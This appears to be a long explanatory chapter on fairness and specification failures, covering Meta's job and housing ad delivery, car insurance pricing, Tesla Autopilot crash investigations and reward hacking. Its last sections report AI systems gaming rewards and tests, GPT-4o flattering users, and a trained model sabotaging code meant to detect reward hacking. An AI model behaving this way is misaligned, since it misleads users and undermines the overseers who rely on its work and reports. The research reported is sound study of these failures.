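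Imana, Shen and colleagues point out two more gaps in the settlement. It counts views instead of people, so an ad that 100 men see once and one woman sees 100 times would pass. It also counts every ad equally, however many views it gets. In a sample of nearly 33,000 political ads, the largest 19 per cent received 79 per cent of the views. If housing ads are similar, Meta could leave most views uncorrected and still meet the target for race, though nobody has shown that it does so.

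They also tested the system by running the same ads with and without it. They used ads for things other than housing, such as golf and a hair product, and switched the system on by declaring them as housing ads. In all 18 comparisons by race, the variance was above 10 per cent without the system and below 10 per cent with it, as the settlement requires. However, across all 36 pairs the ads reached 9.8 per cent fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12 per cent more. Meta had passed the burden of fairness on to advertisers and to the people who no longer saw their ads. The researchers also tried splitting the advertiser's budget, which reached more people in every group and cost less, so the extra expense was avoidable.

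The results for job ads were worse. The researchers took the hair product ad, which they expected Meta to show mainly to Black women, and declared it in turn as a housing, employment and credit ad.

| How the researchers declared the same ad | Share of views by Black users |
|---|---|
| Not in a special category (no VRS) | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

The estimated eligible ratio for Black users was 42 per cent. The system therefore worked where the settlement bound Meta to a target, but did little where Meta had adopted it voluntarily. The test used one ad shown to three audiences, so the exact figures may not hold for others. Still, it is hard to call the skew in job ads unavoidable when Meta had a working correction for housing ads.

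### The Dutch and French rulings

Global Witness took its findings to equality bodies in Europe together with Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights foundation, and two French groups, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures.

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled on 18 February 2025 that Meta's Irish subsidiary, which runs Facebook's advertising in Europe, had indirectly discriminated by sex in showing job ads to Dutch users. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral-looking practice puts one group at a disadvantage, so the ruling did not require proof that Meta intended it. According to Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented the complainants, the Institute reasoned that showing job ads is a service under Dutch equal treatment law, and that Global Witness's tests were enough to create a presumption of discrimination, which Meta then had to refute.

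According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, Meta acknowledged that data about a user's sex can be part of its algorithm, and did not refute the claim that this could promote stereotypes. The Institute held that Meta has a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and neutralise any it finds, and that Meta had not shown that it did either. The restrictions on advertisers could not fulfil this duty, because they apply before the auction starts.

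France's equality watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. It found that the system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender", as quoted in HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*, and called this indirect discrimination. It gave Meta three months, which ran out in early 2026, to make the display of job ads non-discriminatory. In November, a Meta spokesperson said, "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options."

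If Meta contests such findings further, its natural defence would be that it shows people relevant ads. It would then have to explain why relevant job ads require so large a skew, and its own system for American housing ads makes that harder. Meta could point to the lost reach and the extra 12 per cent. These are real drawbacks, but the budget-splitting experiment suggests better engineering could reduce them.

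In the United States, the question of job ads is still before the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for discrimination at work. Real Women in Trucking, an organisation of female lorry drivers, filed a charge there in December 2022. The charge alleges that Meta steers job ads away from women and older people, according to Gupta Wessler, one of the organisation's law firms. Filings with the agency are not public, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre notes. Meta declined to comment on the charge.

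Regulators can check whether Meta has fixed the problem without seeing its code. The job ads for Domino's and Instacart cost at most $50 each to run, and the whole study by Imana, Korolova and Heidemann cost about $5,000. Anyone with an advertiser's account can repeat it and see whether Meta still shows the Instacart ads more to women and the Domino's ads more to men.

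## Car insurance prices that follow expected losses

Two European equality bodies ruled against Meta even though it could say that it shows people relevant ads. Car insurers have a stronger position, because most American states' laws treat a price difference as fair when it reflects a difference in expected costs. In 2017 ProPublica reported that drivers in mostly minority neighbourhoods were paying more than their risk could explain. The Property Casualty Insurers Association of America replied in *Insurance Premiums are Based on Risk of Loss* that pricing is "fair and objective" and that insurers never collect or use a customer's race, income or ethnicity. If an insurer's prices do follow expected claims, they are usually legal.

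### What actuaries mean by fair

Actuaries, who calculate risks for insurers, call a premium fair if it matches what the insurer expects to pay out on the policy. The insurer estimates this amount by multiplying the average number of claims that similar drivers make in a year by the average cost of a claim. It then adds something for expenses and profit.

American law adopted this idea in the 1940s, when insurers accepted state regulation in return for an exemption from federal antitrust law, according to ProPublica's *Minority Neighborhoods Pay Higher Car Insurance Premiums Than White Areas*. Most states then passed laws saying that rates should not be "inadequate, excessive or unfairly discriminatory". A rate is inadequate if it can't cover the claims, and excessive if it yields too much profit. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the state regulators' joint body,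 supplied the model for these laws. The NAIC defines discrimination as price differences that "fail to reflect equitably the differences in expected losses and expenses".

That is some way from the everyday meaning. Under this definition, charging a reckless driver and a careful one the same price is unfair discrimination. Charging a poor neighbourhood more than a rich one is not, as long as its residents cost more to insure. (Using race itself is a separate matter, and Illinois, for example, forbids it.)

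To show that it complies, an insurer files its rates with the state's insurance department. The filing gives a base rate, the factors that raise or lower it, such as the driver's age and address, and the claims data behind them. An actuary has to show that a factor is correlated with higher claims, but American actuarial standards don't require proof that it causes them. Engineers would call this verification, because the insurer is showing that its prices meet a specification set by the legislature.

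### Two drivers and a postcode

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 drivers in each of two postcodes, Hillside and Dockside. It knows nothing else about them.

| Invented figures | Hillside | Dockside |
|---|---|---|
| Claims in a year | 50 | 80 |
| Average cost of a claim | £4,000 | £4,000 |
| Expected claims per driver | £200 | £320 |
| Postcode factor (the average of £260 = 1) | 0.77 | 1.23 |
| Premium, with £100 for expenses | £300 | £420 |

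Joan lives in Hillside and Martin lives in Dockside. Both are 45, drive the same model of car and have had no accidents, but Martin pays £120 more for insurance. Some of the difference may be due to Dockside's roads. If they are busy and badly lit, Martin is more likely to have an accident there however well he drives. But if Dockside also has many drivers under 25 and Hillside has none, part of the £120 is due to his neighbours' inexperience.

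Say the roads account for £70 and the young drivers for £50. Once the insurer asks for everyone's age and prices it separately, Martin's premium falls to £370. If he then lets the insurer track his driving and turns out to brake gently, it might fall to £310. Each of these premiums is actuarially fair, because each equals

E[claims | x] + expenses

where x is whatever the insurer knows about him. Martin therefore has no single fair price until somebody decides what belongs in x, and the principle that premiums should match expected claims can't decide that.

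*Driving Change* (2025) describes a University of Bristol study that collected more than 1,000 British car insurance quotes for the same 40-year-old woman with the same five-year-old hatchback, changing only where she lived. The age profile of the local population affected her price, as did local crime and collisions.

### Why insurers charge by risk

Insurers argue that matching price to risk "promotes fairness", in the words of NAMIC (2024), a trade association of mutual insurers responding to a study by Washington DC's regulator. If Joan and Martin both paid £360, Joan would be paying £60 a year towards Martin's accidents. A government that wants to help Dockside could use taxes, which take account of income, whereas a flat premium would take the money from every careful driver in Hillside, including the poor ones.

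Competition also makes flat pricing hard to keep up. A rival that uses postcodes can offer Joan £300, and she and her neighbours will leave. The first insurer is left with Dockside drivers who cost £420 each and pay £360, so it has to raise its price to £420. This process, which economists call adverse selection, leaves Joan and Martin paying what they would have paid if the first insurer had used postcodes from the start.

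It is a good argument for why one insurer can't ignore a factor that its rivals use, but a much weaker one against a law that bans the factor for everybody, because then no rival can use it to offer Joan a lower price. She also can't easily go without insurance, since almost every American state requires it. But a ban makes Dockside drivers customers nobody wants, and insurers can discourage them without changing the price. Bill Corley, who became an agent for the insurer Farmers in Los Angeles in 1977, told ProPublica that he could officially sell policies anywhere, but that managers "would nitpick" the ones from minority neighbourhoods.

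### What a driver can't change

Martin can slow down, but he can't do much about the risks in Dockside, so many people think it unfair to charge him for them. Lack of control can't be the whole objection, because nobody controls their age either, and few people mind that a 19-year-old pays more than a 45-year-old. One difference is that everybody is young once, so the cost of age-based pricing roughly evens out over a lifetime, while somebody who spends their whole life in places like Dockside never gets the lower price.

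The more serious worry is that a factor may stand in for race or poverty. In 1940 Thurgood Marshall, later a Supreme Court justice, asked the insurer Travelers why it had refused to cover his car. The company said this was because he lived in a "congested area", meaning Harlem, and not because he was Black. Congestion does cause accidents, so the explanation could have been true or a pretext, and Marshall had no claims data to check it. In 2017 a spokesman for the insurer USAA also mentioned congestion when ProPublica asked about neighbourhood prices.

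Insurers' use of credit scores and occupations also leads to higher prices for minorities. ProPublica calculated that car insurance quotes came to 11 per cent of household income in mostly minority ZIP codes, compared with 5 per cent in mostly White ones.

### Premiums and payouts in four states

None of this would show that insurers were breaking their own rule that prices should follow expected losses. ProPublica and the magazine Consumer Reports tried to test that directly by comparing premiums with claims. They asked every state for payouts by ZIP code, but only California, Illinois, Missouri and Texas had them.

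ProPublica's *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices* compares each insurer's quotes for one imaginary customer, a 30-year-old teacher with a clean record, excellent credit and a Toyota Camry, with the average payout per insured car in each ZIP code, across all insurers. The reporters fitted separate curves for minority and other areas to see what an insurer charged in each when losses were about the same.

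In Illinois, 33 of 34 companies charged at least 10 per cent more, or close to it, in minority areas, and the other charged 9 per cent more. In Missouri, 21 of 25 companies charged over 10 per cent more, as did 9 of 18 in Texas and 8 of 21 in California, though in those three states the gap appeared only where losses were high. In one pair of Chicago neighbourhoods, the price was higher where losses were lower. Insurers had paid out $172 a car in mostly minority East Garfield Park and $216 in mostly White Lake View, but Geico quoted the teacher $409 in East Garfield Park and $338 in Lake View.

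Much of the statewide Illinois result is a gap between Chicago and the rest of the state. State Farm's main company charged 19 per cent more in minority areas across the state but no more within Chicago, where only eight companies had a gap above 10 per cent. Part of the reason may be a 1972 law, meant to help Black drivers, that requires each insurer to charge one price for bodily injury cover throughout Chicago.

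James Lynch, chief actuary of the Insurance Information Institute, an industry body, rejected ProPublica's comparison. His article *I.I.I.: Why ProPublica Auto Insurance Report Is Inaccurate, Unfair and Irresponsible* (Insurance Journal, 2017) objects that it sets one person's premium against the losses of everybody in the ZIP code. For example, people who drive 10,000 miles a year might cost $200 to insure, and people who drive 5,000 might cost $100. Everybody in one area might drive the higher mileage, and everybody in a minority area the lower. An insurer would be right to charge a high-mileage driver $200 in either area, but by ProPublica's measure it would be charging twice the local risk in the minority area.

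Lynch's logic is sound, and the reply in Insurance Journal's *ProPublica, Consumer Reports Hit Back, Cite ‘Errors’ in Industry Criticism* (2017) doesn't really address it. The reporters said they had repeated the analysis with more than 40 other kinds of customer and found similar results. But in Lynch's example every kind of customer would show the gap, because the local average is misleading. The reporters had a better answer to his objection that one insurer's losses may differ from the state average. Nationwide had disclosed its own losses in a California filing, and using those figures increased the gap at one of its subsidiaries from 14 to 21 per cent.

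Lynch's explanation works only if drivers in minority areas are cheaper to insure than the teacher in ways that the quotes already reflect, perhaps because they drive less or buy less cover. That is plausible, especially outside California, where the loss data didn't adjust for how much cover people had bought. But nobody outside the industry could check it. The reporters invited insurers to publish their losses by ZIP code, but Lynch had already told them that this would give away something valuable. The study is good evidence that the prices needed an explanation, but it doesn't prove that they departed from expected claims.

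### The British "ethnicity penalty"

Britain's regulator has since seen the kind of data that ProPublica wanted. The dispute there began in 2022, when Citizens Advice, a charity that helps people with debt and consumer problems, reported that people of colour might be paying £250 a year more for car insurance than White people. It called the difference an ethnicity penalty. A later analysis of 20,495 of the charity's debt clients put the difference at £307 after adjusting for age, sex, income and disability, but it had no data on claims.

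Journalists found similar gaps between places when they compared quotes at 6,000 English addresses, as Insurance Post's *Exploring the ethnicity penalty in insurance* describes. A 30-year-old teacher with a Ford Fiesta would pay an average of £1,975 in Princes End, near Birmingham, and £2,796 in nearby Great Bridge. Official scores for crime and road accidents were similar in both, but Great Bridge has a larger minority population.

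In December 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published a much larger study, *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, by Barakov, Barrett and colleagues. They analysed 6.1 million policies from insurers with 57 per cent of the market and matched each policy to the ethnic make-up of its neighbourhood, an area of 1,000 to 3,000 people. They also had the insurer's forecast of each policy's claims costs, so they could compare drivers whom insurers considered equally risky.

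Premiums were much higher in areas with more minority residents, but forecast claims were higher there too and explained most of the difference. In Luton, where 43 per cent of residents are from ethnic minorities, the average premium was £627. The gap was almost £300 before any adjustment, and £28 after adjusting for forecast claims, the driver's age, whether the area was urban and a few details of the policy. In Ipswich, the adjusted gap was £4. Barakov and colleagues can't say what explains the remainder, but it might reflect overheads or a margin that insurers add where they have little data.

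Citizens Advice's £307 is an estimate of how much more people pay, while the FCA's £28 is an estimate of how much of the extra insurers' forecasts can't account for. A driver in Luton has to pay the full £627 however much of it the forecasts account for.

The study also depends on the forecasts being right. If insurers' models exaggerated the risk in minority areas, adjusting for the models' output would hide the error. The researchers checked for this, but 53 per cent of the figures for actual claims were missing or zero, too many to rerun the main analysis. The data they had were fairly reassuring, since forecasts exceeded actual claims by roughly the same amount in most areas, and by a smaller proportion where more minority residents lived. The researchers did not investigate why claims cost more in those areas.

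On this evidence, British insurers mostly do what they say. Their position is also better than Optum's in one important way, because claims are what a premium has to pay for, whereas Optum's customers used cost as a proxy for illness. The remaining disagreement is about whether drivers should pay according to predicted claims at all, and more data from insurers won't settle it.

### Predicting who will put up with a rise

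Insurers can use the same data and the same kind of model for a different objective. In price optimisation, the insurer predicts each customer's claims and also how likely that customer is to leave if the price goes up. It then picks the price that maximises

expected profit = (price − cost) × chance that the customer renews at that price

Two drivers might each cost an insurer £400 a year in claims and expenses, but one compares prices every year and the other renews out of habit.

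| Invented figures | Compares prices | Renews out of habit |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of renewing at £440 | 80% | 95% |
| Expected profit at £440 | £32 | £38 |
| Chance of renewing at £500 | 20% | 85% |
| Expected profit at £500 | £20 | £85 |
| Price that the model picks | £440 | £500 |

Both predictions can be perfectly accurate, but the second driver pays £60 more for the same risk, so the insurer can't say that the price follows expected losses. In 2014 Maryland banned price optimisation as "unfairly discriminatory", and by 2017 more than a dozen states had limited it. Allstate had disclosed in filings that it was using it in at least 24 states, although its spokesman told ProPublica that the company "uses the likelihood of loss to price insurance".

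Shops and airlines charge what customers are willing to pay, and insurers have never followed their actuaries' figures exactly, because managers have long trimmed increases to avoid losing customers. NAIC (2021) notes that each state's regulators decide how much adjustment is acceptable. But drivers are legally required to buy car insurance, and the software can adjust the price for each customer. The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Urges States to Follow Texas's Lead and Ban Price Optimization* adds that the people who pay more are those without the time or means to shop around. ProPublica noted that nobody had studied the effect on minority neighbourhoods.

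Texas restated its ban in September 2026, as home insurance premiums there rose steeply. "Insurance is about pricing risk, not pricing the customer," the state's insurance commissioner, Amanda Crawford, said in the Texas Department of Insurance's *TDI issues guidance to safeguard consumers from discriminatory pricing* (2026). Regulators may find such a ban hard to enforce, because an insurer could use a factor such as years with the company either to predict careful driving or to identify customers who are unlikely to switch.

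The FCA chose a rule that is easier to check. Since January 2022, it has barred British insurers from charging a renewing home or motor customer more than they would charge an equivalent new one. According to the FCA's *Roadmap for retail insurance*, customers no longer face the same penalty for staying. The rule doesn't forbid the model, so an insurer might still quote a high price to a new customer who seems unlikely to look elsewhere.

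### When the law overrules a correct prediction

Bans on price optimisation require insurers to base prices on expected losses, but other laws forbid them to use some factors that predict those losses. Young men, for example, have more serious accidents than young women, and insurers across Europe used to charge them more. A European directive of 2004 prohibited this in principle but let countries exempt insurers that had accurate statistics to justify the difference. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer association, challenged the exemption, and on 1 March 2011 the Court of Justice of the European Union struck it down, with effect from 21 December 2012.

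The Court didn't dispute the statistics. It reasoned that the directive's aim was equal treatment of men and women, and that an exemption with no end date would defeat that aim. Juliane Kokott, the Advocate General who advised the Court, had argued that sex was a convenient substitute for things like driving habits, which are harder to record, and that convenience did not justify using it.

The ruling shifted some of the cost of insuring young men onto young women. If young men cost £1,200 a year to insure and young women £800, and there are equal numbers of each, a single premium is £1,000. Every young woman then pays £200 more than her expected claims, including those who can least afford it. Insurers may still ask about the car, the mileage and the driver's job, which all differ between men and women, so some of the old price gap can return. If drivers accept the surveillance, insurers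 could avoid both problems by recording how each person drives.

Some American states have similar rules. California makes insurers give a driver's record more weight than their location. In September 2026 the state's insurance commissioner, Ricardo Lara, proposed to stop insurers from using marital status, according to Insurance Journal's *California Insurance Commissioner Proposes End to Marital Status Use in Auto Rates* (2026).

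A less drastic Colorado law of 2021, summarised in the Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021), forbids insurers to use outside data or predictive models that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and several other characteristics. Under the statute, a model discriminates unfairly if it is correlated with such a characteristic and leaves the group worse off by more than the reasonable correlation with losses and costs. If Black drivers' claims were 12 per cent higher and a model charged them 20 per cent more, only the excess would be unlawful. The law therefore keeps actuarial fairness but makes insurers show that it holds for each group, which ProPublica tried to check from outside.

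The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) extended the detailed rules from life insurers to car and health insurers on 15 October 2025. The rules cover credit scores, shopping habits, education, location and data from devices in cars. An insurer must keep an inventory of its models with the "clearly stated purpose(s)" of each, have its board oversee them, and take responsibility for any it buys from vendors. It must also have a system for finding racial discrimination, using tests that the state will prescribe, and for correcting it.

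The state has not yet prescribed them. It circulated a draft for life insurers in 2023, and in April 2025 the American Academy of Actuaries was still commenting on what data to collect for a car insurance test. On 10 June 2026, three weeks before car insurers' first full reports were due, the state reissued a bulletin excusing them from describing any such tests until it adopts standards, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*. For now, car insurers in Colorado must tell the state what each of their models is for, but they don't have to report whether Black drivers pay more than their claims would justify. Connecticut may go further, as Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*.

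## A car and a chatbot that performed as designed: the view from safety research

Insurers can answer critics by showing that their prices meet a specification the legislature wrote. Engineers who study accidents hear the same defence of machines and seldom accept it. If a system did what its makers told it to and somebody died, the engineers conclude that the makers specified the wrong thing.

On 7 May 2016, near Williston in Florida, a lorry turned left across a highway in front of a Tesla Model S travelling at 74 miles an hour. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof, and the driver, Joshua Brown, died. He had been using Autopilot, Tesla's combination of cruise control that keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead and automatic steering that stays in the lane. Neither Brown nor the car braked. Two federal agencies investigated, and both found that Autopilot had worked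 as designed, but they drew very different conclusions from that.

### "Nor any incidents in which the systems did not perform as designed"

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, closed its inquiry in January 2017. Its investigators reported in *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) that they found no defect.

Their reasoning about the brakes is hard to fault. The Tesla's emergency braking engaged only when both its camera and radar detected an obstacle. The camera's software was trained to recognise vehicles from images of their rear ends, and the radar was set to detect objects moving in the same direction as the car. The side of a trailer crossing the road fit neither description. Engineers limit the targets because braking hard for no reason is also dangerous. NHTSA asked a dozen manufacturers whether their systems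 could brake for crossing traffic, and none had designed one to do so. On a test track, a Mercedes did no better than a Tesla.

That left the driver, to whom the lorry should have been visible for at least seven seconds. Tesla had instructed drivers in its manual to stay fully attentive. Its engineers had considered that people might stop watching the road or fall asleep, and had added warnings. NHTSA accepted the warnings as adequate. It also calculated that the rate of crashes per mile serious enough to set off an airbag had fallen by almost 40 per cent after Tesla installed automatic steering. But that figure covers every mile the cars drove, with Autopilot on or off, so it doesn't show that Autopilot made driving safer.

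The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes, but it does not regulate cars. In September 2017, its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that Tesla's system "worked as designed" in a fatal 2016 crash in Florida. He added that the system had given the driver "far too much leeway" to turn his attention elsewhere (Claims Journal, *NTSB Says Tesla Automation Contributed to 2016 Fatal Florida Crash*, 2017).

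The evidence came from the car's records and is set out in the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of Brown's last trip, and the car detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. It warned him seven times. Each time, he touched the wheel briefly and Autopilot stayed on.

Tesla used force on the steering wheel as a proxy for the driver's attention. The NTSB called it a poor proxy, because driving is mostly visual and a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road. Cadillac had already designed a camera to track the driver's head. The investigators also criticised Tesla for letting Autopilot run on roads it was not meant for. The manual restricted automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads, but the highway near Williston had junctions where lorries turn across the traffic.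 The car could identify the type of road from satellite positioning and map data, but Tesla hadn't programmed it to disable Autopilot on unsuitable roads.

The NTSB named the lorry driver's failure to give way and Brown's inattention as the probable cause, and found that the design of Tesla's Autopilot had contributed to the inattention. Brown's family objected to people saying that the car had killed him.

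### An attentive driver as part of the design

Jackson's formula from requirements engineering, E, S ⊢ R, shows where the two agencies disagreed. It means that the assumptions about the world, E, and the specification, S, must together guarantee the requirement, R. Here R is roughly that the car doesn't hit anything. S made no provision for crossing traffic, so E had to include a driver who was always watching. The software satisfied S, but E was predictably false. As the NTSB pointed out, psychologists had known since at least 1993 that people are bad at watching a machine that rarely needs them.

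NHTSA had mostly compared Autopilot with Tesla's own specification and with what other manufacturers were selling. But it could have used its own findings to support a harsher verdict. It described distractions of more than seven seconds as "uncommon, but foreseeable" and accepted that manufacturers have to design for inattentive drivers. The agencies' real disagreement was over whether a warning that a driver could dismiss with one hand was enough.

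*Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) reports NHTSA's review of 956 Tesla crashes. Investigators excluded about half, mostly because the data were insufficient, the other vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was off. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. At least 13 fatal crashes apparently involved foreseeable misuse. NHTSA wrote that Tesla's "weak driver engagement system" did not suit what Autopilot allowed drivers to do, and that the mismatch had led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings.

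These counts show that NHTSA was too optimistic about the warnings in 2017. To tell whether Autopilot is more dangerous than ordinary driving, we would also need to know how many miles people drove with it on.

### Why requirements are the usual suspects

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has long argued that accidents like Autopilot's are typical of software. In *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, she examined five failures from the 1990s and concluded that in most cases the components had worked as specified.

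The Mars Polar Lander is her clearest example. Each leg had a sensor to detect touchdown, and the software had to cut the engines within 50 milliseconds of landing to keep the craft from tipping over. The sensors also gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, high above the ground. Engineers knew this, but nobody wrote it into the software's requirements, so the programmers didn't allow for it. The lander was most likely lost because the software treated the false signal as a landing and cut the engines at 40 metres, so the craft hit the surface at nearly 50 miles an hour. Testing the program against its requirements would not have found the mistake.

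The Ariane 5 rocket, which reused software from Ariane 4, exploded on its first flight in 1996. Its designers had assumed that any error in a guidance computer would be a random hardware fault, so they made the computer shut itself down and hand over to an identical backup. When the software received an unexpected number, both computers shut down, "exactly as they were designed to do".

Some of Leveson's cases fit less well. A Titan rocket put a satellite in a useless orbit because an engineer entered the wrong constant, and the Mars Climate Orbiter was lost because a file used English units instead of metric ones. Those look like ordinary mistakes in carrying out a specification, although better checks would have caught them. Five accidents are also a small sample. But Leveson writes that almost all the software accidents she knows of happened because the software did the wrong thing, rather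 than because it stopped working. If she is right, a vendor who proves that the software met its specification has ruled out only the less likely explanation.

### A standard for hazards without a fault

The car industry now has a standard for such hazards, ISO 21448. It covers the safety of the intended functionality, which ISO (2022) defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies". These can be gaps in the specification or limits on performance, such as a camera that works poorly in low sun. Unlike ISO 21448, the industry's older safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions, such as a failed chip or a bug, and is based on the assumption that the intended behaviour is safe.

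The text includes a worked example that is close to the Florida crash. ISO (2022) imagines a Level 2 system, meaning one that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises, with a camera to check that the driver is paying attention. Harm requires three things to coincide:

- something on the road makes the system steer wrongly
- something in the cabin stops the camera from noticing an inattentive driver
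- the driver is in fact inattentive, and doesn't correct the steering in time

A car can crash even when every part is in working order. At Williston the braking system couldn't recognise the lorry, a touch on the wheel sensor counted as attention, and Brown wasn't watching. Engineers who follow the standard have to look for such combinations before release, so the analysis can't end with "it worked as designed".

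The standard also requires engineers to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", such as a driver's lack of attention, but excludes deliberate acts that clearly violate the intended use. The boundary between the two is disputable. In September 2026 a congressman, Raja Krishnamoorthi, cited 43 videos of people who appeared to be asleep in moving Teslas, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). He also asked whether NHTSA had checked what happens when drivers use hats or sunglasses to defeat the cabin camera. Falling asleep is plainly foreseeable. Wearing sunglasses to fool the camera is closer to abuse, but a manufacturer that knows many drivers do it can hardly call it unforeseeable.

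Under a standard like this one, Optum would have had to plan for hospitals using its cost model to choose patients, instead of calling that "incorrect use" afterwards.

### Rewards, and how systems exploit them

Engineers write a lander's requirements in sentences, but when developers train an AI system by reinforcement learning, the specification that training uses is a number called the reward. The system tries something, a program or a person scores the result, and the training process adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Anything the score leaves out does not directly affect what the system learns.

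The standard illustration comes from *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*, by Clark and Amodei (2016), then at OpenAI. They trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players earn points for hitting targets along the course. They expected a high-scoring agent to finish the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although the boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored about 20 per cent more than human players.

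Researchers call this specification gaming, which means satisfying the literal specification without achieving what its author wanted. When the specification is a reward, the usual term is reward hacking. Neither term implies that the system understands the rules and wants to cheat, and the boat did not. Both are related to Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart and usually summarised as the idea that a good measure stops being good when people make it a target. Brown's hands on the steering wheel are an example in which a human did the optimising. Touching the wheel may be decent evidence of attention when a driver isn't thinking about the sensor, but it is much weaker evidence when the driver does it to silence a warning.

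A little algebra shows why pressure on a measure spoils it. Let the score be M = V + N, where V is what one cares about and N is everything else that raises the score. Suppose that V and N are independent and normally distributed around zero, with variances σ²_V and σ²_N. Among the cases with a given score m, the average value is

E[V | M = m] = m × σ²_V / (σ²_V + σ²_N)

If the variances are equal, half of an outstanding score is N. This is disappointing but not harmful, because choosing a higher score still gets more V on average. The harm comes when N is easier to increase than V, or when increasing N reduces V, as it did for the boat. A system under strong pressure to score well will then learn to produce N.

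### Flattery in GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. Some measure whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, and others whether users like it. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This was sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". Its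 assessment is tentative, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own.

Suppose a user asks whether to put all her savings into a friend's restaurant. The model could give an honest answer or a flattering one, and the total reward is

R = (1 − u) × main signal + u × thumbs signal

where u is the weight on the thumbs.

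| Invented scores | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Thumbs signal | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Total reward if u = 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Total reward if u = 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The honest answer scores higher until u passes 0.43. Above that, the flattering answer scores higher, even if nobody decided that flattery is good. Training makes the higher-scoring answer more likely across many conversations, so a modest change in the weights can noticeably change how the model behaves.

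OpenAI's standard evaluations, which cover things like mathematics, coding and chat, found nothing alarming, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of users who had the old one. Users seemed to like the new model. But the test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, the same kind of evidence that OpenAI had just added to the training. If users reward flattery, a flattering model does well in both training and the test. The A/B test therefore gave information about what people enjoyed, but almost no independent evidence that the new reward was a good one.

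Some of the expert testers, who talk to each model before release, had said that the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They had no measurements to weigh against the A/B test results, and OpenAI released the update, which it later called "the wrong call". In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI could have offered a version of the works-as-designed defence, since the model did what its rewards encouraged and users approved. It didn't, partly because its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI had stated the purpose correctly there, but the reward didn't match it. CarCorp, whose target drifted from good leads to credit scores, had no such document to check its cut-off against.

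The company restored the old version and promised to test for sycophancy before release, treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a launch even when the A/B tests look good, and give more weight to what testers notice. It also planned an earlier trial with volunteers for some launches. These changes address the missing test and the ignored testers, but leave open whether thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings belong in the reward at all. According to *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, former OpenAI employee Ryan Lowe thought that including them was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

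### Passing the tests without doing the work

Passing tests is only a proxy for doing what the user asked, even in coding, which seems to need less judgement than conversation because a program either passes or doesn't. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often language models exploit the difference. It takes programming tasks from two standard collections and changes the tests to contradict the written instructions, in some cases by altering an expected answer by one. A program that follows the instructions must then fail, so every pass is a shortcut and can be counted without guessing at the model's intentions.

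GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, passed 76 per cent of the tasks in one set. Models edited the tests, added special cases that returned the expected answers, or redefined when two values count as equal.

Fairly simple changes helped a great deal. In another set of tasks, giving GPT-5 the option to stop and hand the problem to a human cut its rate from 54 to 9 per cent. On a collection of shorter problems, stricter instructions about what to do when the tests were wrong cut the rate from more than 80 per cent to about 1 per cent. Hiding the tests almost eliminated the behaviour, but it also removes feedback that honest programmers rely on. The tasks were artificial, since real tests are usually compatible with the instructions, so the 76 per cent figure doesn't show how often GPT-5 did this in ordinary work. The experiment is more useful for comparing remedies. The large effect of wording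 suggests that the problem arose partly because the developers had left things out of the instructions.

Learning to reward hack can also lead a model to misbehave outside the task. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on real coding exercises where those tricks worked. The model learned the tricks and also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to the exercises. When asked to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it sabotaged the work 12 per cent of the time.

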